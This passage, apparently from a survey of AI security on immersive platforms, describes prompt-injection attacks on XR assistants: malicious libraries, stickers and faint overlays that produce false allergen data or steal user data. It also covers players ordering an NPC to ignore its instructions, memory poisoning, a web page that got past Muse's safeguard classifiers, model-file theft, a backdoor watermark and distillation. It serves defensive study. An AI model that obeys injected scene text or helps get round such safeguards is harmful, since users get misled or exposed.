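In most of the attacks in *Evil Vizier*, the attacker is the author of a software library. Developers often add other people's code to their apps, for instance from GitHub or the Asset Store of Unity, a widely used game engine. The malicious library does its advertised job but can also access whatever the app leaves public, such as events, text fields and the scene. It can't reach anything the app keeps private or stop a query the app has started, so it changes what surrounds the query. Unity lets all the code in an app share the scene, whereas web browsers often isolate outside code from the rest of a page.

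| System | Language model | Public element altered | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuestCameraKit on Meta Quest 3 | GPT-4o | Event that signals a hand gesture | Hears a false answer in place of the real one |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Meta AI, based on Llama | Real surroundings | Hears wrong product facts or an advertisement |
| Google's XR-Objects on Android | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Virtual overlays | Sees false prices, names or allergy information |
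| Microsoft's LLMR on HoloLens 2 | GPT models | Text field that holds the request | Gets wrong or obstructive objects, or loses private data |

QuestCameraKit is a set of sample projects for connecting the Quest 3's camera to AI models. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a Meta package but credit an individual developer in their reference list. The user makes a hand gesture and asks a question, and the headset reads the answer aloud. The malicious script waits for the gesture and sends its own query, timed so that its answer plays over the real one. In one test, the false answer gave the opposite of the door's true direction. In others, it was an unrelated story or an advertisement for a cosmetics shop's sale. When the script asked for a plainly dangerous instruction, GPT-4o refused, and the user would have heard only the refusal.

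A malicious library could do something similar with a recorded voice, but the language model makes the false answer fit the question and the scene.

The attack on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses requires no library, because the attacker changes only the surroundings. In a test with a sticker on a packet of biscuits, the assistant named a different brand and reported about 200 calories instead of about 170. Text on a computer screen made it say hello instead of describing the screen, or mention the cosmetics sale. Of the four attacks, this one is the easiest for an outsider to attempt, since it takes only a printed label.

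Zhang and colleagues also tested the glasses on scenes with ordinary hazards. The assistant explained how to wash the dishes without mentioning a phone among them. It also suggested a microwave time for a bowl containing only a metal spoon. GPT-4o missed the phone too, but warned about metal in the microwave. These are errors rather than injections, though an attacker could arrange such a scene without leaving any suspicious text.

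XR-Objects, a Google prototype that runs in the background, detects objects, cuts each one out of a screenshot and queries Gemini 2.0 Flash for facts such as its name, price and calories. It shows the results in a menu beside the object. Because the screenshot includes virtual overlays, the malicious library drew text across the screen that was faint enough for a person to overlook but still readable by the model. The menu then showed a price of $9,999 for a drink. Other text made it show 50 calories whatever the true figure, or say that a product contained no allergens. Most shoppers would notice the wrong price, but someone with a nut allergy could not easily detect the false allergen information.

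LLMR generates code for virtual objects on request, using a chain of language models that plan the task, describe the scene, write the code and inspect it. The request is stored in a public text field before it reaches the model that writes the code, and the library can change it there. A user who asked for a sphere got a cube, or a sphere with a larger cube over it. An invisible block could stop the user from clicking on anything. Other changes deleted all the existing objects in the scene, or recorded the user's position and motion-sensor readings. The inspecting model let all of these changes through. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a shared world the library could attach the recordings to a shared object, where another user could collect them.

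All four attacks are proofs of concept. Zhang and colleagues give examples of inputs and results but no success rates across users, so it is unclear how often the attacks would work. They tested single-user tasks, and a crowded virtual room might make an attack easier to hide or harder to aim. They also did not measure whether people would act on the false answers, although the earlier experiment with deceptive content on Apple's Vision Pro suggests that many would.

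The four demonstrations used models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated them on the models' successors. The closest newer work is *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies physical prompt injection against camera-based assistants, especially AI smart glasses. It reports that defences that act on either the input or the model's internal representation of it can make the attacks less successful.

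### AI characters and their secrets

The person attacking an AI character is often the player talking to it. In May 2025, soon after Epic Games added an AI-voiced Darth Vader to its game Fortnite, players got him to swear, and Epic quickly issued a fix. The players needed no malicious code or hidden text because the character was designed for conversation. Such an outburst mostly embarrasses the company, but on a social platform other people, including children, may hear it.

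Players can also try to get information out of a character. *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets* (Shiomi, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with John, a nobleman in a medieval town who once belonged to a secret council. The developer instructed the model to hide this from the player under all circumstances. The researchers sent John 30 messages. Some asked about the council directly, and others tried to win his trust or ordered him to ignore his instructions. The researchers ran one small model, with 3.8 billion parameters, on an ordinary computer and judged the replies by hand.

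They counted 3 leaks in 30 attempts, but all three are debatable because none of the replies plainly states that John was a member of the council. In one, John said he sought the council's knowledge. In another, he expressed disbelief that the player had belonged to it, and in the third he mentioned rumours about it. A stricter judge might have counted no leaks.

But the test also made things hard for the attacker. Each message started a new conversation, whereas a real player can keep talking for hours and share successful tricks with others. If every message had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 messages would produce at least one leak with probability

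1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The experiment is too small to give a leak rate for commercial games. Real attempts are also not independent, and a larger model might do better or worse than this one. Still, the experiment suggests that an instruction to keep a secret offers weak protection, since even a low leak rate per message is a problem when thousands of people are trying to get the secret.

A safer design keeps the secret out of the prompt. The game server could store John's past and add it to the model's input only after the player has found a certain letter. Until then, nothing the player types can extract it from the prompt, although the model might infer it from other clues. For the same reason, developers should not put passwords, unreleased storylines or other players' data in a prompt. A player could still collect John's replies and train an imitation of him, because that requires no secrets.

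### Altered memories and retraining

Many assistants store facts about their users so people don't have to repeat themselves. An attacker who changes a stored fact can affect conversations long after the attack. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose assistants. *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a flaw, found by security researcher Johann Rehberger, that let attackers save false information and malicious instructions in a ChatGPT user's long-term memory.

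Attackers may also want to steal an assistant's memories. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how a malicious PDF could make ChatGPT send a user's recent conversation history to an outside server. According to a summary of another Embrace The Red post, a single compromise of Microsoft's Copilot was enough to leak emails and passwords from any later conversation, until Microsoft fixed the flaws in early 2026.

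The most recent case involves Muse, the personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. Muse is a cloud assistant, not a metaverse platform, and it works through the online accounts a user connects to it. Each user's copy has its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), the security firm NebuSec showed in November that a malicious web page could copy and alter a user's conversations and stored memories without any approval prompt appearing. NebuSec says Meta's Muse team fixed all the flaws before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this.

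The attack exploited an ordinary software flaw. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, the page ran code on the virtual machine when Muse exported the page as a document through its built-in browser. The case therefore shows that an attacker can alter stored memories, but not that injected text alone would be enough to do so. It was a laboratory demonstration, with no reported victims.

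No one seems to have published a comparable attack on an AI character's memory in a virtual world, but a false memory that Ana has agreed to share her location could make a guide character tell strangers where she is. She would find this harder to trace than a wrong price, because the poster that planted the memory might be in a room she left a month ago. A platform could record where and when each memory originated, show the list to the user and save nothing from the scene without her consent. Embrace The Red similarly warns against assistants that save memories automatically without an audit log.

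Retraining on logged conversations could spread the damage further. Suppose a company picks 1,000 dialogues at random from 100,000 to fine-tune a virtual shopkeeper. An attacker would need about 1,000 successful injections to get ten poisoned dialogues into the selection, the same number that *PoisonForge* used. One person would struggle to type that many, but a poster on the wall of a busy virtual room might produce them.

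### Defences for language models

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to keep events and text fields private. This would close the routes they used against QuestCameraKit and LLMR, but it would not stop an attack that uses a sticker on a packet. It is also a weak barrier inside an app, because C#, the language of Unity scripts, has a feature called reflection that often lets code reach private fields in the same program. To keep a malicious library away from the rest of the app, the platform has to isolate it.

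They also recommend hiding the developer's instructions, because they found it harder to attack QuestCameraKit, whose instructions were private, than XR-Objects, whose instructions were public. However, the two systems also used different models and could be attacked through different routes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. Hiding the instructions may slow an attacker, but players can try to extract them just as they tried to extract John's past.

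Keeping scene content separate from instructions addresses the cause more directly. XR-Objects could exclude a malicious overlay by sending the plain camera image instead of the screenshot. Zhang and colleagues also suggest masking virtual text or marking the parts of an image that software has added. A fully virtual room has no plain camera image, but the platform could send a list of the objects in view and who made them. However, creators name their own objects and could put an instruction in a name.

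A stricter method uses two models. The first examines the scene but can return only a value in a fixed format, such as a number for the price. The second receives that value and can take actions, but it never sees the scene, so instructions placed there, such as to send a message, can't reach it. The method suits simple questions better than open-ended requests, such as help with a printed manual, where the assistant needs the full text. The value could still be wrong or falsified by an attacker, so allergy information should come from the manufacturer's records, not from a picture.

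A second model can instead check for attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 14 malicious instructions from the LLMR attack and, separately, on the code that each one produced, asking whether each contained any of five kinds of attack. GPT-5 flagged 4 instructions and 4 pieces of code, catching 6 of the 14 cases in total. It was particularly poor at noticing altered objects and data theft, perhaps partly because the question about the code didn't include the user's original request. Code that reads the user's position is normal in a navigation app but suspicious in response to a request for a sphere. Zhang and colleagues report no test on harmless code, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

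Muse also has separate models that inspect its main model's inputs and outputs (Sheasha, 2026, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*). They missed an attack in which a researcher's web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the assistant to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta paid the researcher $90,000. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that Meta's classifiers now detect the original technique and 100 variations of it, but that Meta published neither independent confirmation nor a false alarm rate. An attacker who knows about the classifiers will look for a variation they miss.

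Newer models can be much more resistant. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark. If the same rate applied to a malicious poster read by the assistants of 10,000 visitors to a virtual room, the attack would still succeed about ten times. The true number could be far from ten because every assistant would read the same text, which might work on nearly all of them or none.

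Since neither the model nor the checker catches every attack, the platform should also limit what an assistant can do. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) describes a Meta support chatbot that could complete an entire account recovery, so an attacker could take over someone's account more or less by asking. A chatbot that could only explain the recovery process would not have had this problem. Similarly, a virtual tour guide does not need permission to make purchases or delete objects.

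Muse's designers assumed that attackers would sometimes gain control of the assistant, so they kept passwords out of its reach and sent all its outgoing traffic through a gate called Sentinel. NebuSec got past both protections, in part by exploiting a flaw in the underlying Linux operating system. However, the researchers did not break out of a single user's virtual machine, so they did not reach anyone else's data.

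Asking the user to approve each risky action helps only if the user understands the request. Another Muse flaw, reported in September, could be exploited only if the user pressed "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice, and Meta responded by making its warnings more prominent, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. In a headset, malicious code might be able to press "allow" itself. One of the LLMR attacks simulated a person's interactions with a virtual object, and the same method might work on the "allow" button if the button were an ordinary object in the scene.

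## Theft of model files from headsets and apps

Hand tracking, room mapping and similar tasks usually run on the headset or phone, so anyone who owns the device can try to copy the model file. Researchers have measured how often this works with Android phone apps. Comparable measurements for headset apps are hard to find, so most of the evidence below comes from phone apps.

### Why the models are on the device

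Running a model locally avoids delay, keeps private data on the device and saves the company the cost of servers. Tracking models run locally mainly to avoid delay. A headset that draws 90 frames a second has about 11 milliseconds for each frame, which is often less than a round trip to a distant server takes.

*Meta-Guardian* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. Its model takes 14 numbers that describe a wearer's face and gaze and estimates the wearer's state, such as neutral, stressed or engaged. The developers saved the trained model in ONNX, an open format for exchanging models. A Unity app loads the model on a standalone headset such as the Meta Quest Pro and runs it offline. Running it on the headset is meant to stop psychological data from leaking, but the model file presumably comes with the app.

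A thief can look for the model in the app package, which is the compressed archive that a store sends to the device, or in the device's memory. Even if the stored file is encrypted, the app has to hold the weights in memory in usable form while the model runs.

Copying a file is different from imitating a model's behaviour. Write F(x; θ) for the output of a model with weights θ on input x. Someone who copies the file has θ itself, so the copy agrees with the original on every input. An imitator sees only the answers and trains new weights θ′ so that

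F(x; θ′) ≈ F(x; θ)

for the inputs they have tried. Imitation takes many queries, which a company may notice if the model runs on its servers. Copying a file from one's own phone takes none.

Some attackers measure a device's power use or the timing of its memory while a model runs, and use the pattern to work out the model's structure. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, doubt that many of these attacks are practical, because the attacker's program often has to share memory with the victim's and record a lot of data without being noticed.

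### Measurements on phone apps

The best-known count of apps with unencrypted models comes from *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), for which Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They unpacked each app and searched it for model files and the software that runs them. They found models in 1,468 apps, and in 602 of these (41%) the models were not encrypted.

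To decide whether a file was encrypted, they calculated its entropy,

H = −Σ p_b log₂ p_b,

where p_b is the share of the file's bytes that have the value b. There are 256 possible values, so H reaches its maximum of 8 when all of them are equally common. Encrypted data looks random and comes very close to 8, while most of the unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the limit at 7.99 and excluded files that were merely compressed.

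The 41% figure mostly reflects one Chinese store, which supplied 1,131 of the 1,468 apps and had the highest protection rate, 66%. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models protected those models.

They then tested whether encryption worked by installing 82 of the protected apps on their own phones. They managed to trigger the AI functions of 29 and recovered models from 18 of those. The paper gives this as 66%, a figure that *NeuroDeX* (2025) repeats, but 18 of 29 is 62%.

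Apps release blocks of memory when they have finished with them. The researchers' tool copied large blocks just before their release, and most apps had not wiped the decrypted model first. One lending app had encrypted each model and then encrypted the archive containing them, but the models still appeared in memory unencrypted.

The 18 models and their protections also appeared in other apps, 347 in total, because many developers buy the same models from a few suppliers. The 62% is not an estimate for all protected apps. Sun and colleagues gave priority to apps whose models looked easy to extract, which raised the rate. Their simple tool and limit of two hours per app lowered it, and a more skilled attacker might have recovered some of the other 11.

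Newer work has improved extraction methods more than estimates of how many models are encrypted. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. These apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. The true share of encrypted models is probably higher, because the search relied partly on standard file names and an encrypted model can have any name. The method from 2020 recovered 7 of the 21 encrypted models. *THEMIS* recovered 19, mainly by monitoring the app as it ran to find missing details about the model's inputs and outputs.

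Another tool, DeMistify, extracts models together with the app code needed to use them. According to *NeuroDeX*, it successfully ran 82.73% of the models.

Nayan and colleagues add that theft from memory, unlike theft from packages, cannot be automated across thousands of apps, because someone first has to reach the AI function in each one. Some of the lending apps in the 2020 study, for example, required a local phone number or bank account. Such obstacles would do little to stop a competitor who wants one particular model.

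### Headset apps and Unity

Meta's Quest headsets run a version of Android and install apps from the same kind of package as Android phones, so the same methods should work in principle. *An Empirical Study on Oculus Virtual Reality Applications* (2024) unpacked apps for Meta's headsets, many of them built with Unity, and examined them for payment flaws and leaks of body data such as eye and hand positions. Unity can package a developer's code either in a form that a standard tool turns back into readable source code or as machine code, which is harder to read, and the study covered both kinds of app. It shows that outsiders can take headset apps apart, but it did not look for model files.

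The phone studies contain little about XR software. In the 2020 count, 27 apps did face tracking with ULS, which Sun and colleagues trace to Unity's Asset Store. Repeating these surveys on headset apps would require different search terms, because the 2020 tool looked for the names of phone frameworks and THEMIS looked for TensorFlow Lite. Either could easily miss an ONNX model that Unity loads.

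A headset maker's own tracking models are probably harder to reach than an app's. They are part of the system software, and ordinary apps receive only results such as finger joint positions. A thief would have to break into protected parts of the system, which becomes easier once a headset, such as the Quest 2, stops receiving security patches.

### What a thief gains

Stealing a model avoids the cost of licensing or developing one. Sun and colleagues report that a licence to use a supplier's face models offline costs $50,000 to $200,000 a year. They estimate that developing a model costs $772,040: $9,000 for labelling images, $38,040 for storage and computing, and $725,000 for five engineers' salaries for a year. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a thief mainly saves on labour. Some developers may use another company's licence instead of stealing a model. The researchers found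 60 cases of different companies sharing one licence file, which apps often store without protection.

A stolen model file is less useful if the thief doesn't know what input the model expects. More than 81% of the apps in the 2020 study contained models that took standard inputs, such as pictures, and ran on common software. A headset's gaze model may be less useful to a competitor because it was trained on images from cameras at a particular distance and angle from the eye. The thief might still save time by using it as a starting point for training.

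Second, the attacker gains white-box access for preparing evasion attacks. Phone formats make this a little harder because they are designed only for running a model and lack the functions for calculating gradients. REOM, the tool in *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models*, converts the file through ONNX into a form that supports gradients.

Many developers adapt a public model instead of training their own, which an attacker can also exploit. *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Smart App Attack, which identifies the public model behind an app's model and builds a similar one that the attacker uses to prepare the altered inputs. It succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. All 53 used adapted models, so the result doesn't apply to apps whose developers trained a model from scratch.

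Model theft can do more damage when many apps share the same model. In the 2020 study, 81 apps contained the same model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph. Anyone who learned to fool the model in one app could try the same trick on the others.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider evasion on phones less practical than it sounds, because an outside attacker does not control the phone's camera. But with an age check on a metaverse platform, the attacker may be the phone's owner, who does control it. A teenager with a copy of the model could test pictures of a face until one passed. If the check runs entirely on the phone and the platform trusts the result, changing the app to report "adult" would be easier still, so the platform should make the decision on its own servers.

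A stolen file might also reveal something about the people whose data trained the model. Nayan and colleagues list membership inference among the attacks that become easier, because the thief can see the model's weights as well as its outputs, but they do not measure how much easier. The concern is serious in theory for gaze and movement models, because their training data is recorded from people's bodies.

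### Encryption, obfuscation and trusted hardware

The table compares the main defences. Huang, Zheng and colleagues collected the figures for the second, third and fourth defences from the papers that proposed them, and each figure is for one system.

| Defence | What it stops | Reported or likely cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File encryption | Copying the model straight from the package | Managing keys; slower loading | Decrypted weights in memory |
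| Binding the model to one app (MMGuard) | Use in another app; loading of altered models | Start-up 50–69% longer, or 449 ms on average | The checks, which run on the thief's device |
| Obfuscation (ModelObfuscator) | Easy reading of the model's structure | About 1% slower, 20% more memory, 3.2–59.8 MB added to the app | The model's function, which a thief can still use |
| Trusted hardware (TZ-LLM) | Reading weights from ordinary memory | First word 5.2–28.3% later, further text 1.3–4.9% slower | Whatever runs outside the protected area |
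| Splitting between device and server | Copying the complete model from the device | Network delay and server costs | The part on the device |
| Watermarking (THEMIS) | Nothing before the theft | Up to 12.76 percentage points of accuracy | The whole model |

Encryption takes little effort, and Nayan and colleagues consider it highly effective against large-scale theft, because a thief can no longer unpack thousands of apps and collect the models automatically. Samsung and Apple both provide it for developers. A company that encrypts its models must also hide the key. Some apps have included the key in the same package as the model, which is little better than no encryption.

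MMGuard ties a model to its app by adding an extra input to some of the model's layers. The model gives correct answers only when that input receives a key derived from the app's signature, so a thief who moves the file to another app gets useless predictions. The automatic version worked on 37 of 43 apps. MMGuard's weakness is that the thief also has the app and can study or alter the code that produces the key.

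Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand by renaming its parts, adding layers that do nothing or turning the whole file into program code. The obfuscated model must still give the same answers as the original, so a thief who doesn't care how it works can run it as it is. A thief who wants the weights can try to undo the obfuscation. DynaMO, an obfuscation method that splits the real weights between pairs of operations, reduced the share of weights that attackers could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but used 28.1% more memory. Several research tools, including *NeuroDeX*, now try to recover models from compiled code.

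Trusted hardware is the strongest of these defences against theft from memory. It is a protected area of the processor whose memory the rest of the device cannot read, even if the attacker controls the operating system. Ideally, the weights are unencrypted only there. But the protected area usually has little memory and poor access to the graphics processor, and in 2020, 54% of the apps with models used the graphics processor. A headset also needs its graphics processor for drawing, and users would notice slower hand tracking.

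Developers can reduce the load by protecting only part of a model. NNSplitter, for example, keeps 0.002% of the weights in trusted hardware, and the accuracy of the exposed part falls to 10%. Other systems disguise the weights before passing them to the graphics processor. The ArrowMatch attack defeated some of these disguises in large language models. A private model adapted from a public one has weights that point in similar directions to the public weights, so an attacker can match the two sets and recover the private weights.

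Support for developers is also poor. When Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies about their leaking models, five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one was waiting for better hardware. In 2026, Huang, Zheng and colleagues still found no widely adopted software that would let ordinary developers run different kinds of model in trusted hardware. Research interest is strong, though. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that theft was the subject of about a quarter of those on attacks and half of those on defences. None of the defence papers covered evasion attacks against on-device models.

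### Keeping part of the model on a server

A company can also divide a model so that the device never has all of it. The device computes the first layers and sends the result to a server, which computes the rest:

answer = G(H(x)),

where H is the part on the device and G the part on the server. A thief who extracts H still lacks G, and would have to train a replacement for it.

This defence has been tested much less on phones than encryption or trusted hardware, so its merits have to be judged mostly by reasoning. It suits translation and moderation, where a short delay is acceptable, but not hand tracking, because it brings back the round-trip delay. The intermediate result H(x) may also reveal a lot about x, so sending it gives up some of the privacy that was a reason to run the model locally. If G comes from a public model, a thief could start from the same model and have much less to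 rebuild.

Storing the whole model on a server keeps the file off customers' devices, but an intruder or a dishonest employee could still copy it from the server. But a break-in doesn't necessarily expose a company's models. The researchers who broke into Meta's assistant Muse, for example, did not report reaching any model weights.

### Marking a deployed model with THEMIS

A watermark is a hidden behaviour that lets a model's owner recognise a stolen copy. THEMIS adds one to models inside finished apps. The researchers intend it for app stores, since many developers don't know how to mark a model. With the developer's permission, the store would mark the model before publishing the app and keep a secret list of test inputs and expected answers.

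The mark is a backdoor triggered by a small pattern in the picture. To test a suspicious app, the store shows it pictures with the pattern and counts how often the model gives the chosen wrong label. The store doesn't need to open the app, so the test can work even if the thief has encrypted the model file.

TensorFlow Lite files are read-only, and the official tool for converting them back no longer works. THEMIS instead generates code from the format's published specification, which defines where each layer and weight is stored. This code reads every part of the file into an editable copy and can write the changed copy back as a valid model.

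The tool then has to find new weights without ordinary training, which needs gradients. It changes only a layer near the output, where the scores for all the labels are

T = HW + b.

Each row of H holds the features of one picture with the pattern, W holds the layer's weights and b its constants. Suppose a marked picture of a stop sign scores 9 for "stop" and 2 for "go straight". THEMIS swaps the two scores, does the same for the other marked pictures, and calls the result T′. The new weights are

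W′ = H⁺(T′ − b),

where H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H, which gives the closest fit when no weights produce the desired scores exactly. This takes one calculation instead of many rounds of training. The tool finally puts the marked model back into the app.

The THEMIS researchers tested three model designs on four sets of pictures. With plenty of suitable data, the marked models gave the chosen label for 92.6% to 98.8% of the pictures with the pattern and lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. An app store may not know what data a model was trained on, so the researchers also tested the method with pictures from an image generator in place of the original data. The marked models then gave the chosen label for 80.1% to 89.6% of the pictures with the pattern, but lost up to 12.76 points of accuracy, which few developers would accept. The researchers treat a rate of 40% as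 evidence of theft, a threshold they chose by comparing 100 marked models with 100 clean ones.

THEMIS succeeded on 327 of 403 real apps (81%), meaning that the app still ran and its model responded to the pattern. It failed on the others because of unknown decryption methods or protections against repackaging. The 81% measures how often the tool could add a mark, not how often it could catch a thief, and success did not require a low loss of accuracy.

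A watermark helps the owner of a model prove that it was stolen, if the owner finds the stolen copy and can get a court or an app store to act. It does not stop anyone from copying or using the model.

The thief may also be able to remove the mark. The THEMIS paper tested three attacks that train an imitation of the marked model, and the mark survived in the imitations. It did not test further training of the stolen model itself, on the grounds that the file format prevents it. That is hard to accept, since THEMIS makes the files editable and REOM restores the gradients that training needs. The 2026 survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, which has the same lead author as THEMIS, acknowledges other weaknesses. A thief could convert the model to another format, or have the app alter its inputs and outputs in ways that disturb the mark without affecting normal use.

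The mark also creates a risk for honest users, because anyone who finds the pattern can use the backdoor. One tested app reads traffic signs for drivers, and its marked model classified a stop sign bearing the pattern as "go straight".

THEMIS would need changes to work on a headset. The researchers tested it on models that choose from a list of labels, and they suggest extending it to other file formats through ONNX. A gaze model would require further changes because it outputs angles and has no label scores to swap.

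## Copying a model and extracting its training data through queries

Even if a model stays on a company's server, anyone who uses it can save its answers. In query extraction, an attacker collects many answers and uses them to rebuild the model or train a close imitation. Related attacks use the answers to learn about the people whose data trained the model. Researchers and AI companies have documented query extraction from cloud services and language models, but no one seems to have published an extraction experiment on an immersive platform's models.

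### Accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out two standards for a copy. Accuracy measures how often the copy gets the task right. Fidelity measures how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included. If F is the original and C the copy, perfect fidelity means that

C(x) = F(x) for every input x.

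Two age-estimation models that each sort 90% of users correctly into adults and minors may agree on only 80% of users, because they can be wrong about different people. A rival company that wants a working age check only needs its copy to be accurate. But a teenager who uses a copy to prepare a picture that will fool the platform needs fidelity, meaning that the copy gives the same answers as the original, because the picture has to exploit a mistake that both models make.

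Even a copy with perfect fidelity may have different weights from the original. In a common type of network, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it does not change the output. An attacker therefore cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them, and can get the original weights only by copying the weight file.

### Solving for the weights of a linear model

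Suppose a model takes two numbers and returns

F(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

The attacker knows this form but not w₁, w₂ or b, and sends three inputs:

- F(0, 0) = 0.5, so b = 0.5.
- F(1, 0) = 2.5, so w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.
- F(0, 1) = −0.5, so w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1.

The attacker can now predict the model's output for any input without querying it. For (3, 2), the output is 6 − 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so an attacker can recover it with d + 1 well-chosen queries, however much data the company used to train it.

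In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues applied this method to logistic regression, which turns the linear sum into a probability p. The attacker recovers the sum by calculating ln(p / (1 − p)), then solves the equations as before. This took an average of 41 queries across their test models, and 113 at most. They also extracted two models from Amazon's machine learning service, using 650 and 1,485 queries, in no more than three minutes each. They had trained these models in their own accounts, so they could check the copies, which agreed with the originals on every input tested.

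### Why copies of deep networks are usually imitations

In a deep network, each layer transforms the output of the one before, so the unknown weights multiply one another and the equations have no direct solution. Attackers instead collect the model's answers and train a copy to give similar ones. The copy can reproduce those answers well but match the original model less closely on other inputs.

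Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to copy a tiny network with 2,225 weights, or five queries per weight. The network returned probabilities, and the copy matched its output on 99.96% of test inputs. When networks returned only the most likely label, the researchers used 108,200 queries per model on average and reached a 99.16% match.

A network can also behave unusually on a tiny fraction of inputs, which an attacker may never try. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks give a non-zero answer only when k input features all have particular values. If each feature can take p values, finding that answer may take about pᵏ queries. With four pixels of 256 brightness levels each, that is about 4.3 billion queries. Ordinary networks are probably easier to copy, but an attacker can't know in advance that a given number of queries will be enough for perfect fidelity.

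Accuracy is much easier to copy. Jagielski and colleagues imitated an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion private images, using queries from a public collection of 1.3 million. An attacker without suitable inputs can generate them and use the model's answers to improve the next batch, a method that *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls data-free extraction. Attackers on a metaverse platform would rarely need this method, because ordinary chat messages and photographs are easy to find.

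Researchers have exactly recovered one part of some commercial language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the last step, in which the model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is often a few thousand, so the score lists are long but can vary in only h independent ways. If h were 2, an attacker with two different score lists could write every later list as a combination of them. The attacker finds h by collecting lists until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and can then calculate W from the same lists, up to an unknown linear transformation.

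The researchers recovered this matrix from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the value of h for gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that the method worked. Afterwards, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack recovers only the last layer, and it relies on token probabilities and a setting that lets users adjust token scores, neither of which is available to a player who hears only a character's voice.

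### Large-scale imitation of language models

In the largest known cases of query extraction, a developer seeks accuracy by collecting a stronger model's answers and training its own model on them. This is distillation without the owner's permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was doing this to OpenAI's models.

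Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives larger numbers for later campaigns.

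| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic had earlier told US senators about 28.8 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. That count covered 22 April to 5 June, so it overlaps with the later one, and adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

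All these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. It says it is highly confident that it has named the right companies, based on network addresses, account details and similar records, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The counts don't measure how many answers ended up in training. Zhipu used most of one batch of exchanges to clean text it had already collected, and Moonshot passed some of its own customers' questions to Claude and gave them Claude's answers. Anthropic adds that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected were enough to produce large improvements. Its reports don't measure how closely any accused company's model matches Claude.

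The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI support the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), where they accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Some details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

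Outsiders can most likely collect millions of answers from a closely watched service, but it is much less certain how much of a model's ability they can copy this way.

### What a metaverse platform's answers reveal

Platforms respond to users in very different ways. The entries below are inferred from what each component has to return, because nobody appears to have measured them.

| Component | What the user receives | What an attacker could copy | Main obstacle |
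|---|---|---|---|
| AI characters and assistants | Text or speech | Style, knowledge and typical reactions | Time spent in conversation |
| 3D and avatar generators | A finished object or avatar | Pairs of requests and results | Daily limits; objects that can't leave the platform |
| Translation | Text or speech | Pairs of sentences | Usage limits |
| Moderation | Usually "allowed" or "blocked" | The boundary near chosen messages or images | Penalties for posting banned content |
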